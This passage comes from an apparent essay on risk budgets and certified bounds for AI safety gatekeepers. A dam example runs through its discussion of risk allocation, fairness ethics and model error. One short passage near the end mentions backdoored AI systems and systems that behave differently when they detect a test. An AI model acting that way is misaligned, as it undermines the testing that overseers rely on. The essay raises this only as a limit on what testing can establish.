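δ(1) + δ(2) + … + δ(n) ≤ P

If every certified bound stays within its share of P, the union bound guarantees that the probability of at least one violation is no more than P, regardless of how the failures depend on one another.

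The simplest rule is to split P evenly. If the town will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood over 50 years, the limit for each year is 1 in 50,000, and only plan A passes. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour for each catastrophic failure also came from an even split over an assumed 100 kinds of failure.

An even split wastes allowance on steps where extra risk brings no benefit. In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams published a better method, iterative risk allocation, designed for vehicles that must steer past obstacles. Such a vehicle can save a lot of time by passing close to a corner but none by driving close to a wall on a straight, so it makes sense to take the risk at the corner. The method starts with equal shares and finds the best plan they allow. It then takes back part of the unused allowance from steps that used less than their share and divides it among the steps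 where the share limited the plan. The planner solves the problem again with the new shares, and the process repeats until the plan stops improving. No round can make the plan worse, because the previous plan still fits the new shares.

One allocation for the dam divides the season's budget of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, among four parts of the season. Suppose crops need extra water only in the middle 50 days. A planner has no reason to keep the reservoir high before or after that, so it runs plan A's rules in the first and last parts.

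| Part of the season | Even share (per million) | Risk used (per million) | Share after reallocation (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Days 26–50 | 25 | 25 | 49.75 |
| Days 51–75 | 25 | 25 | 49.75 |
| Days 76–100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole season | 100 | 50.5 | 100 |

The operators can now run almost twice the daily risk while the crops are growing, and the farms gain from the fuller reservoir. The season's total risk is still within budget, but the town's risk has nearly doubled, from 50.5 to 100 in a million, because the even split left about half the allowance unused. Like any planner with a hard limit, optimised allocation does not count risk below the limit against a plan, so the designer would still want to penalise that risk.

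### A future with no end date

An even split is impossible if the dam may run indefinitely, because any fixed yearly share eventually adds up to more than P. The shares have to shrink. One schedule gives half the budget to the first year, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, which sums to P however long the dam runs. A slower one gives year k the share

δ(k) = P / (k(k + 1))

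This also sums to P, since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and everything except the first term cancels. Statisticians do something similar when they check a clinical trial's results several times before it ends, giving each check a share of the total permitted chance of a false positive.

Suppose P is 1%. Under the halving schedule, plan B passes for six years and plan A for 13. Under the slower schedule, plan B passes for nine years and plan A for 99. No schedule can let either plan pass forever, because yearly shares with a finite sum must shrink towards zero. If each year carries the same independent risk, however small, a flood becomes certain in the long run, so keeping the total risk within a fixed limit forever requires a dam that keeps getting safer.

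### One ledger for many developers

When several developers affect the same town, each needs to know how much of the risk budget the others have used. A shared ledger would list every approved plan with its certified bound, the boundary it puts at risk and the period it covers. Before approving a new plan, a gatekeeper would add the plan's bound to the existing entries and check the total against the budget. It would also have to reserve that amount during the check. Otherwise two gatekeepers could each approve a plan that fits the remaining budget on its own, even though the two plans together exceed it.

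Nobody keeps such a ledger for AI systems' plans. A town council could hardly make a foreign company report to it, and companies may not want rivals to know their plans. At ARIA, Ammann hopes to develop certificates that outsiders can check without seeing the design. These could help with secrecy, since the ledger has to include only the bound, not the method. But a bound isn't enough to recheck how plans interact, so some trusted body would have to see the plans themselves. If a developer never reports a plan, the total also looks lower than it is, and certificates from honest developers can't make up for the missing entry.

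Early plans can exhaust the budget. If the town allows a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten plans at 1 in 10,000 each use all of it. An eleventh plan might supply the hospital with water, and it would be rejected because ten less useful plans arrived first. The regulator could auction the allowance, but a golf course developer might outbid the hospital. Short approvals seem better. If every plan must reapply each year, the regulator can compare old plans with new ones, though investors won't build much on an approval that may not be renewed. The regulator should also approve any plan that lowers the town's total risk, even when nothing is left of the budget. Otherwise the town couldn't build a stronger flood wall, because construction carries a small risk.

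The union bound remains valid when failures are correlated, but if many plans would fail in the same storm, the sum may overstate the risk so much that useful plans are kept out of the ledger. The verifier can correct this by checking the plans jointly, though this takes much more computation. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous. If all hundred certificates rely on the same model of the water-level sensor, and the sensor fails ten times as often as the model assumes, every entry in the ledger can be ten times too low.

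### Carrying over and starting again

Suppose the town's yearly budget is 1 in 10,000 and the operators run plan A for ten years, leaving 99 in a million unused each year. If the unused part carries over, they have 990 in a million saved plus 100 new in the eleventh year, which is more than the 1,000 that plan C needs. The total over 11 years would still be within budget, and saving up for a severe drought might be sensible. But a family that moves to the town in the eleventh year is exposed to plan C's risk without having had the ten safer years. Some carry-over is reasonable within a period when mostly the same people are exposed, as long as a separate yearly ceiling still applies.

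Risk that the operators have already taken has to count against the budget even if no flood followed. It can no longer hurt anyone, but the town agreed in advance to a total that includes it. If operators got their allowance back after every year without a flood, the budget would not limit that total. With a budget of 1 in 1,000, they could run plan C every year and expose the town to a 4.9% chance of a flood over 50 years.

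Risk need not stay on the ledger forever. If it did, one generation could use up the budget and leave the town's later residents unable to approve any risky plan, however much they needed it. If the budget instead reset every 50 years, operators could use one full budget in the year before a reset and another in the year after. A rolling window prevents this by limiting the total over any 50 consecutive years. With a limit of 0.5%, plan B could then run indefinitely, because each year's risk drops off the ledger 50 years later.

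A budget that resets no longer limits the total risk over all time. Over 500 years, plan B has about a 4.9% chance of flooding the town at least once. That seems acceptable for floods, since each generation bears its own risk and gets its own harvests. It is much less acceptable for irreversible harm, such as poisoning the groundwater, because all later generations bear the harm while only the people living at the time benefit. For irreversible violations, the budget should never reset, even though each plan's share will eventually become too small for most plans.

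## Sharing risk fairly among people

A risk budget limits the total danger to a town but doesn't determine who bears it. One household beside the spillway could bear all the permitted risk. Whether a limit can prevent this depends on which probability it applies to.

### Four plans

Suppose that 1,000 people live below a dam, each in a separate house, and the gatekeeper limits the yearly chance that at least one house floods to 1 in 1,000. Three plans use up almost exactly that allowance:

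- The spillway plan gives one resident a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood and puts nobody else at risk.
- The pump plan makes each house depend on its own basement pump. Each pump has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing, independently of the others.
- The breach plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the dam and flooding all 1,000 houses.

All three plans meet the limit. Under the pump plan, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.0009995. Yet the resident by the spillway could reasonably ask why she should carry the whole risk. Under the breach plan, everyone is as badly off as she is.

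Of the first three plans, only the pump plan would pass a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for each person. But the limit would also pass a fourth plan, for a national water supply, that gives each of ten million people an independent 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being poisoned each year. Under that plan, about ten people would be poisoned each year, and the chance of at least one poisoning in a given year is about 99.995%.

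| Plan | Highest risk to one person | Chance of at least one violation | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillway | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Pump | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Breach | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| National | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The expected number of violations is the sum of everyone's individual risks, whether or not those risks are independent. Each of the three columns roughly matches the quantity that matters under one position in the ethics of risk.

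### Justifying a plan to each person

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is right if people can justify it to everyone it affects. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so contractualists compare complaints one at a time and don't add them up. If a doctor can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, the doctor should save Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as Ann's.

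Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when the outcome is uncertain. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, which measures it by a person's prospects beforehand. A 0.1% chance of death gives someone a complaint 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. A virus will kill one million children unless the authorities choose a vaccine:

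1. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
2. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
3. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whose names the authorities know.

Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to about the same number of deaths, but Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1 and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. He starts with a single child, for whom full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives the child 8, and vaccine 2 gives an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about that child would choose vaccine 2, and the same reasoning holds for each of the other 999,999. If the authorities choose vaccine 2, they can truthfully tell every family afterwards that they did what was best for its child when they had to choose,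 whereas they couldn't tell the 1,000 families this if they chose vaccine 3.

The ex post view is based on the complaints of the people who end up harmed. Some child will almost certainly die under vaccine 2, and that child has a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view favours vaccine 1. Scanlon originally held this view but has since changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

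On the ex ante view, the four plans compare as in the first column of figures, so the spillway and breach plans are equally bad and the national plan is no worse than the pump plan. Rüger's version of the ex post view also takes into account the probability that someone will end up with a serious complaint, so it roughly matches the second column. It can't distinguish the spillway plan from the pump plan, but the national plan is unacceptable on this view. Scanlon allows the number of people with complaints to break a tie between equally strong complaints, which would also count against the breach plan.

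*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, a 2012 paper, describes the choice between these views as a dilemma. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, it is hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates. But if only prospects count, contractualism may lead to the same conclusions as cost-benefit analysis, which it was supposed to replace.

Rüger illustrates the second problem with a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A bystander must choose which boxes the villain shoots at, and if he refuses, everyone dies. Shooting at the one weak box would kill the person inside. Shooting at the 25 strong ones would crack the glass and permanently disfigure the hostages inside, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that he should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage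 has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Shooting at that box then gives everyone an expected well-being of 9.62, against 9.52 for shooting at the strong ones. The ex ante view therefore implies that the bystander should let one person die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury, which Rüger regards as just the kind of trade that contractualists set out to forbid.

In the dam example, a developer could benefit from not knowing who is at risk. If the modellers never find out which house lies in the spillway's path and treat all 1,000 as equally likely, each resident's risk comes out at 1 in 1,000,000, and the spillway plan looks as fair as the pump plan. One philosophical remedy is the "objective ex ante" view in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, which discounts complaints by the objective risk. The resident in the spillway's path would presumably keep her complaint however little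 the modellers knew. A credal set is a more practical remedy. If it includes every possible location of the spillway's path, the worst case for each resident puts their own house there, so everyone's certified bound is 1 in 1,000 and the developer has a good reason to find out where the water would go.

### Adding up the harm

Aggregative views sum the expected harm across everyone, as in the last column of the table. On these views, a violation matters equally whoever suffers it, so fewer violations are better. The breach plan is therefore wrong, the national plan is even worse, and the spillway and pump plans are equivalent.

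This matters most when a regulator can't protect everyone. Suppose that for the same money it can either halve the risk in the national plan or remove the spillway resident's risk. Halving the national risk prevents five expected poisonings a year, while protecting the resident prevents one expected flood in 1,000 years. The ex ante view still favours the resident, because her risk falls by 1 in 1,000 and each citizen's by only 1 in 2,000,000. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all, and that it can't be a complete ethics of risk.

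Frick accepts something similar. He imagines a miner, Jones, trapped underground. The mine could instead spend the money for his rescue on safety, which would cut each of 100 future miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would save Jones because nobody else faces certain death, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future miners it would save 20 on average, and Frick concedes that at some number the loss of life must outweigh Jones's complaint. Rüger replies that a moral theory isn't worth much if its defenders can call in other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. This criticism is fair for a theory but weaker for a gatekeeper, because its designers can write down several principles before they see any plans.

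In *Risk Equity*, Viscusi would abandon limits on individual risk. He thinks fairness requires equal trade-offs rather than equal risks, so regulators should spend the same amount per life saved in every area of policy. This would save more lives, and he argues it would also help minorities who lose out when politics determines where the money goes.

The usual objection to adding up different people's harms is that nobody suffers the total. C. S. Lewis observed that if two people in a room each have a toothache, no one feels twice the pain. The objection is strong against a sum of headaches but weaker against the national plan, where each of the ten expected victims suffers a full poisoning. It would become serious again if the specification put flooded gardens and deaths in the same total, because enough flooded gardens could then outweigh a death.

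### A fair exchange of risks

The table also leaves out who benefits. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* notes that large projects such as power plants often put a small group at risk to benefit a different group. A 1 in 1,000 risk to the spillway resident seems fairer if she owns the farm that the plan irrigates than if she gets nothing from it.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes this the main test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Like McCarthy, he starts from the idea that people have a right, though not an absolute one, not to have risks imposed on them. In Charles Fried's account, people exchange "normal" risks, and Hansson extends this exchange to different kinds of risk and benefit across a society. In his view, others may expose a person to a risk only if it is part of a fair social scheme of risk-taking that benefits that person.

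Nozick's objection to Fried, about children who die before they can impose any risks, has less force here because a child can gain from hospitals and electricity without ever endangering anyone. The pump plan would probably meet Hansson's condition if all 1,000 residents shared in the harvest, and the national plan might meet it if everyone got cheap, clean water. The spillway plan would fail the condition unless the resident gained enough from this plan or others, however much the city gained.

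A verifier could check part of this by comparing each person's expected gains and losses over all approved plans. It would need a record of both benefits and risks, and the result wouldn't settle whether the scheme was fair. A resident who gains £1 a year while the farms gain millions is better off with the scheme, but she has a reasonable complaint about the terms.

### Equal risks and large disasters

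Spreading risk evenly can make a disaster more likely. Suppose a plan is certain to flood one resident's house and leave another's safe. To be fairer, the operators change it so that each house has an independent 1 in 2 chance of flooding. The expected number of flooded houses is still one, but there is now a 1 in 4 chance that both flood.

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that this conflict is general when individual risks are independent. The case of two people shows why. Let their risks add up to s, and let q be the chance that both are victims, which is the product of their risks. For a fixed s, q is largest when the risks are equal. If u(k) is how good society considers an outcome with k victims, the expected value is

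(1 − s + q) u(0) + (s − 2q) u(1) + q u(2)

Making the risks more equal raises q, which improves the total only if u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). A society that wants equal risks must therefore prefer a 50% chance of two deaths, and otherwise none, to one certain death. A society averse to catastrophes prefers the one certain death, so nobody who judges plans by the number of deaths alone can consistently want both to equalize risks and to avoid catastrophes.

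*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, a note in the same journal, reports people's preferences between the certain death of one person among N, whom nobody can yet identify, and an independent 1 in N risk of death for each of them. Both options have one expected death, but in a large population the independent risks give about a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. A wish for equal risks implies a preference for the independent risks, but most people in the study showed an aversion to catastrophe instead, at least for choices of this kind.

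Operators can sometimes equalize people's risks without exposing them all to harm at once. Suppose they have to open one of two floodgates, each of which would flood a different resident's house. If they toss a coin to choose, both residents face a 1 in 2 risk, but only one house floods. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes the fairness of such a process from fairness in who eventually dies. The coin toss makes the process fairer, though one resident still loses a home and the other doesn't. A rule that only counts victims treats the coin toss and a deliberate choice alike.

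### What happens beyond the limit

Banks have a similar problem with value at risk, the loss that a bank has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. This is a quantile, so it doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are. In the same way, a plan can pass a rule that allows a 1% chance of a violation whether that violation would harm one person or a million.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four conditions that a good measure should meet:

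- Two activities together have no more risk than the sum of their separate risks.
- Doubling an activity doubles its risk.
- An activity that never does better than another has at least as much risk.
- Adding a certain sum of money lowers the risk by that sum.

Value at risk can fail the first condition. Take two independent plans, each with a 0.8% chance of a flood. Each passes a 1% limit, so its loss at the 99% level is zero. Together they have a 1 − 0.992² chance of at least one flood, or about 1.6%, so their combined loss at that level is above zero. Heath, one of Artzner's co-authors, draws the practical conclusions in the talk *Coherent Measures of Risk* that value at risk can discourage diversification and doesn't allow a firm to divide a risk limit among its activities.

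A planner deciding where to build 1,000 houses could run into the first of these problems. If all the houses are below one dam with a 0.8% chance of breaking, the layout meets the 1% limit. If the planner puts half of them below a second dam with the same independent risk, the chance of a flood rises to 1.6% and the layout fails. The expected number of flooded houses is eight either way, but splitting them up reduces the chance of losing all 1,000 from 1 in 125 to 1 in 15,625. To meet the limit, the planner has to keep all the houses where a single dam break would flood them.

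Conditional value at risk, also called expected shortfall, fixes this. De Brouwer (2019) defines it as the average of a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If that share is 1%, the worst outcomes with one dam are the 0.8% in which 1,000 houses flood and another 0.2% in which none do, so the average is 800 houses. With two dams, the average is about 503. A cap of 600 would therefore accept the safer two-dam layout and reject the one-dam layout.

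The average number of violations in the worst thousandth of outcomes is about 1 for the spillway plan, 1 for the pump plan, 1,000 for the breach plan and 22 for the national plan. This measure singles out the breach plan, which the limit on any violation couldn't do. It also reflects very rare disasters. If the national plan had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of poisoning all ten million people at once and otherwise harmed nobody, the average would be 10,000. But the measure still treats the spillway and pump plans alike, because it counts victims without regard to who they are. It also requires more work from the verifier, which must bound the probabilities of various numbers of violations instead of the probability of one event.

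### Frequency–number curves

Regulators of chemical plants often use a frequency–number curve, or FN curve. For each number N, it shows how often an accident would kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the site's curve should stay below it.

HSE gives one point on such a line, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. As with the borrowed limits for individual risk, a political judgement about one place became a precedent for others. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as flooding from a burst dam.

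If we apply the criterion to the original dam anyway, it rules out plan C, which could be tolerable under HSE's limit for individual risk. Plan C kills 50 people once in 1,000 years, which is five times the permitted frequency. Plan B would meet the criterion because it does so only once in 10,000 years.

The regulator also has to choose the slope of the line. If an event with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. If it must be 100 times as rare, the limit is 1 in 500,000. The steeper line gives extra weight to catastrophes, so by Keeney's result it may conflict with equalising individual risks. The "societal risk curve" that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for AI would require the same choice.

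HSE assesses an industrial activity as a whole, such as everything one company makes and stores at one location, or an entire cross-country pipeline. This prevents an operator from splitting a dangerous site into several units, each with a curve below the line. The criterion is weaker in practice, however, because HSE's current policy is not to enforce improvements when the only concern is societal risk, although operators should make the cheaper ones voluntarily. This policy is set out in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards.

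HSE already combines individual and societal concerns when it advises on new housing near chemical plants. It generally advises against a significant development if the risk of death for a typical resident exceeds 10 in a million a year, and doesn't object on safety grounds if the risk is below 1 in a million. Between these figures, it looks more closely at how many residents there would be, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed.

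### A combined test

A gatekeeper could use three caps together. Let r(i) be the certified bound for person i over a year:

- For each person, r(i) ≤ c.
- For everyone together, r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n) ≤ m.
- For each N from 50 upwards, the chance of an event with N or more victims is at most F(N).

The first cap protects each person's prospects, as the ex ante view requires. The second limits the total harm and so guards against plans like the national one. The third limits catastrophes. Starr would probably have approved of this combination. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he thought that autocracies and military organisations put too much weight on society-wide risk, while democracies also consider risk to the individual.

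For illustration, let c be 1 in 100,000, m be 0.1, and F(N) be 0.01/N, which gives HSE's 1 in 5,000 when N is 50. A fifth plan tests the last cap. Two hundred villages of 50 people each lie behind a long river embankment. Each year the embankment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at one unpredictable point and flooding the village behind it. Each villager's annual risk is 1 in 200,000, and the expected number of victims is 0.05 a year.

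| Plan | Cap per person | Cap on expected violations | Cap on large events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillway | Fails | Passes | Passes | Rejected |
| Pump | Passes | Passes | Passes | Approved |
| Breach | Fails | Fails | Fails | Rejected |
| National | Passes | Fails | Passes | Rejected |
| Embankment | Passes | Passes | Fails | Rejected |

Each cap rules out a plan that the other two would allow. The line F(N) is also better than a single limit of 1 in 5,000 for 50 victims. A plan with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing ten million people at once would meet that single limit and both of the other caps, but it would exceed F(10,000,000), which is 1 in a billion.

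The caps should apply to the risk that a plan adds. Otherwise they would block Frick's vaccine 2, with its 1,000 expected deaths, even though every child would die without it. An employer could also manipulate a per-person cap by regularly replacing workers, which keeps each worker's risk low without making the job safer. HSE avoids this by assessing a hypothetical person who stays in a fixed relation to the hazard, for example by working there 40 hours a week. The cap on expected violations also helps, because replacing workers doesn't lower the total.

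The three caps depend only on each person's risk and on how likely various numbers of victims are. Two plans can match on both and still seem very different. Suppose each plan exposes ten thousand people to a 1 in 100,000 risk, independently of one another, but those people live all over the region under one plan and all in its poorest district under the other. If one plan passes, so does the other. *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* treats the distribution of deaths among groups as a separate concern from the number of deaths. A designer could add a cap for each group, but someone would have to decide which groups to list, and these caps would not protect a group that nobody thought of.

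Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, also point out that a method that uses only individual risks and the number of deaths can't take into account how many others a person dies with. Under one plan, two of four neighbours might only ever lose their homes together, while the other two only ever lose theirs alone. Under another, all four might share both kinds of loss equally. Each person's risk and the chances of losing one or two homes could be the same under both plans. The second plan may well seem fairer, but the combined test gives both the same result.

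Adding more conditions won't solve every problem of this kind. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) examined six conditions for sharing a given total risk fairly between just two people and found that only some of them can be met at the same time.

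## Checking that the certified bound holds in the world

A limit on anyone's risk protects them only if the certified bound is right, and the verifier proves that bound within a world model. If the modellers overlook a crack in the dam, the town can flood even if the proof has no errors. A limit should therefore be no lower than the evidence can support. A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 gives little reassurance when there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong.

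### Adding the chance of model error

Let b be a plan's certified bound and e the probability that the model or the proof contains an error that matters. Without such an error, the risk is at most b. With one, it could be anything up to 1. The real risk is therefore at most b + e. For plan B, with e at 1 in 1,000, that comes to

0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, or 1.1 in 1,000,

which is 11 times the certified bound. The same allowance removes most of the difference between the dam's three plans:

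| Plan | Certified bound | Bound with model error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.001 in 1,000 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |

The certified bound for plan C is 1,000 times as high as the bound for plan A, but only about twice as high once the allowance is included. Plan A is still the safest choice, but it would be dishonest to tell the town that the plan's risk is 1 in 1,000,000.

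A regulator can subtract the allowance, e, from the tolerated risk before setting the limit. If the town tolerates a real risk of 1 in 500 and e is 1 in 1,000, the limit for certified bounds should be 1 in 1,000. If the town tolerates only 1 in 10,000, no certified bound is low enough, and the modellers have to reduce e first.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this for a model that might go wrong at any step. Suppose the chance of error is at most ε per step over n steps, and a proof shows that the plan meets its specification within the model. People should then assign a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ to the plan meeting its specification in the real world. If ε is 1 in 100,000 a day and the season lasts 100 days, this probability is 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.999, so the chance of error over the season is again about 1 in 1,000. To keep that chance within 1 in 10,000, the modellers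 would have to show that ε was no more than about 1 in 1,000,000 a day.

This formula suits a model that can stop being accurate, for example because a sensor wears out. The chance that a mistake was made at the start doesn't grow over time. Over 50 years, plan B's certified risk adds up to about 5 in 1,000, but a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers overestimated the spillway's strength stays at 1 in 1,000, because it would be the same mistake every year.

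### Why flaws dominate very small estimates

The sum b + e assumes that any error makes a flood certain, which is usually too pessimistic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a more exact formula. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument for safety is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. A reader who finds the argument solid might give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The reader should then put the overall probability of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

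The correction matters much more for small estimates than large ones. If the dam's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, and an error would mean a 1 in 10 chance of a flood, plan A's risk rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. Plan C's rises only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues argue that an error is as likely to make an ordinary estimate too high as too low, but that correcting an extremely low estimate will almost always raise it.

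Error rates in other fields are a rough guide to the error rate in a formal proof. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would need retracting if every journal received the scrutiny of the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. These rates make it hard to defend a tolerated probability e of one in a million without a special reason.

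Ord and colleagues divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. A gatekeeper's formally verified proof checker should prevent most calculation errors, but it doesn't prevent model errors like the one in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

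Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, physicists put the chance of creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound. The argument did have a flaw, because the physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have been around to observe the alternative. The experts missed this, and nobody corrected it until the collider had been running for five years. The flaw did no harm, since the corrected estimate was even lower.

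*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same problem about the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist had spoken of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that small, the chance that it is wrong matters far more than the estimate itself.

### What testing can add

Testing doesn't depend on a world model in the same way, but it takes far too long to check a model's estimates of very small probabilities. If the yearly chance of a flood is p, the chance of n seasons without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below p, an engineer needs this chance to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/p flood-free seasons. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it gives the 30,000 flood-free seasons mentioned earlier, which must be independent of one another.

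Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering a million without one. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that the estimate may stop holding, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to self-driving cars.

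In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing can't establish the reliability of life-critical software. For aviation's tolerated failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one could take over when another failed. If two versions each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, both fail together only once in a million hours. Butler and Finelli replied that confirming this independence would also take impossibly long tests.

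Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. By that rule, 30 dry seasons at the dam would give about an even chance of another 30.

An AI system can also be harder to test than a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues mention backdoors that are cryptographically hard to find without the trigger, and systems that behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day.

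Tests are much more useful for checking parts of the model. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions with smaller, more common events. In the dam's model, the chance of a sensor failure is 0.005 a day, so the operators should see about five failures in ten seasons. If they see 50, they have found a tenfold error in ten years instead of 30,000. They can also check the model's assumption that the sensor doesn't fail more often during storms.

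### Doubts about modelling people and societies

Sensor failures can at least be counted, but critics doubt that anyone can model the systems that matter most for AI safety. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no one has fully translated the physical world into symbols. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered bugs in the program, but not the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

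Biology is harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, a verifier would need to simulate a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. Scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of one brain, so even the starting data would be missing. Society may be even harder to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, the modellers would have to predict who might repost it and how its readers would react.

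Dickson also doubts that a proof would be easy to check from outside. An inspector may confirm every line and still not know whether the proof describes the machine in front of them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and wants it to be part of safety research, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

A commenter replied that Dickson was asking more of verification than its supporters do. For example, a DNA synthesiser can refuse a list of known pathogens without a model of the human body. The reply works for that example, though the machine would block only the pathogens on the list. Dickson also assumes that supporters want to prove a failure rate of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept a bound above zero. Dickson's objection still applies, because a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs an adequate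 model just as much as a bound of zero does.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies of their own:

- The world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that a poorly understood system gets a weaker guarantee.
- The modellers don't have to predict what people will do. They can specify a set of possible behaviours and require the bound to hold for every one of them.
- Every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world. If no model is good enough to show that a system is safe, there is probably no other way to show it either. A written model at least exposes the assumptions.
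- An AI system could be dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and in that case accurate models of the world must be possible.

Under the second reply, the model lets the dam's operators press any button at any time. They could then open the gates onto the town, so in the worst case a flood is certain. The designers would have to add an interlock that prevents this whatever the operators do. If the interlock fails with a probability of 1 in 10 million a day, it adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the season's bound. The guarantee no longer depends on assumptions about how the operators will behave, but even that much extra risk would take plan B over a limit of 1 in 10,000.

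The third reply is fair, but it shows only that verification is no worse off than the alternatives, which isn't enough to justify a very low limit. The fourth is the least convincing, because an attacker needs a model of only one route to its goal, while a verifier's model has to cover every relevant effect of a plan.

### How far verification had come by 2026

Formal verification has a good record with software. Ammann, in the 2026 version of ARIA's thesis, cites a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems with formally verified components, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks. The proofs showed that a program behaves correctly, but they didn't bound the probability of a physical accident.

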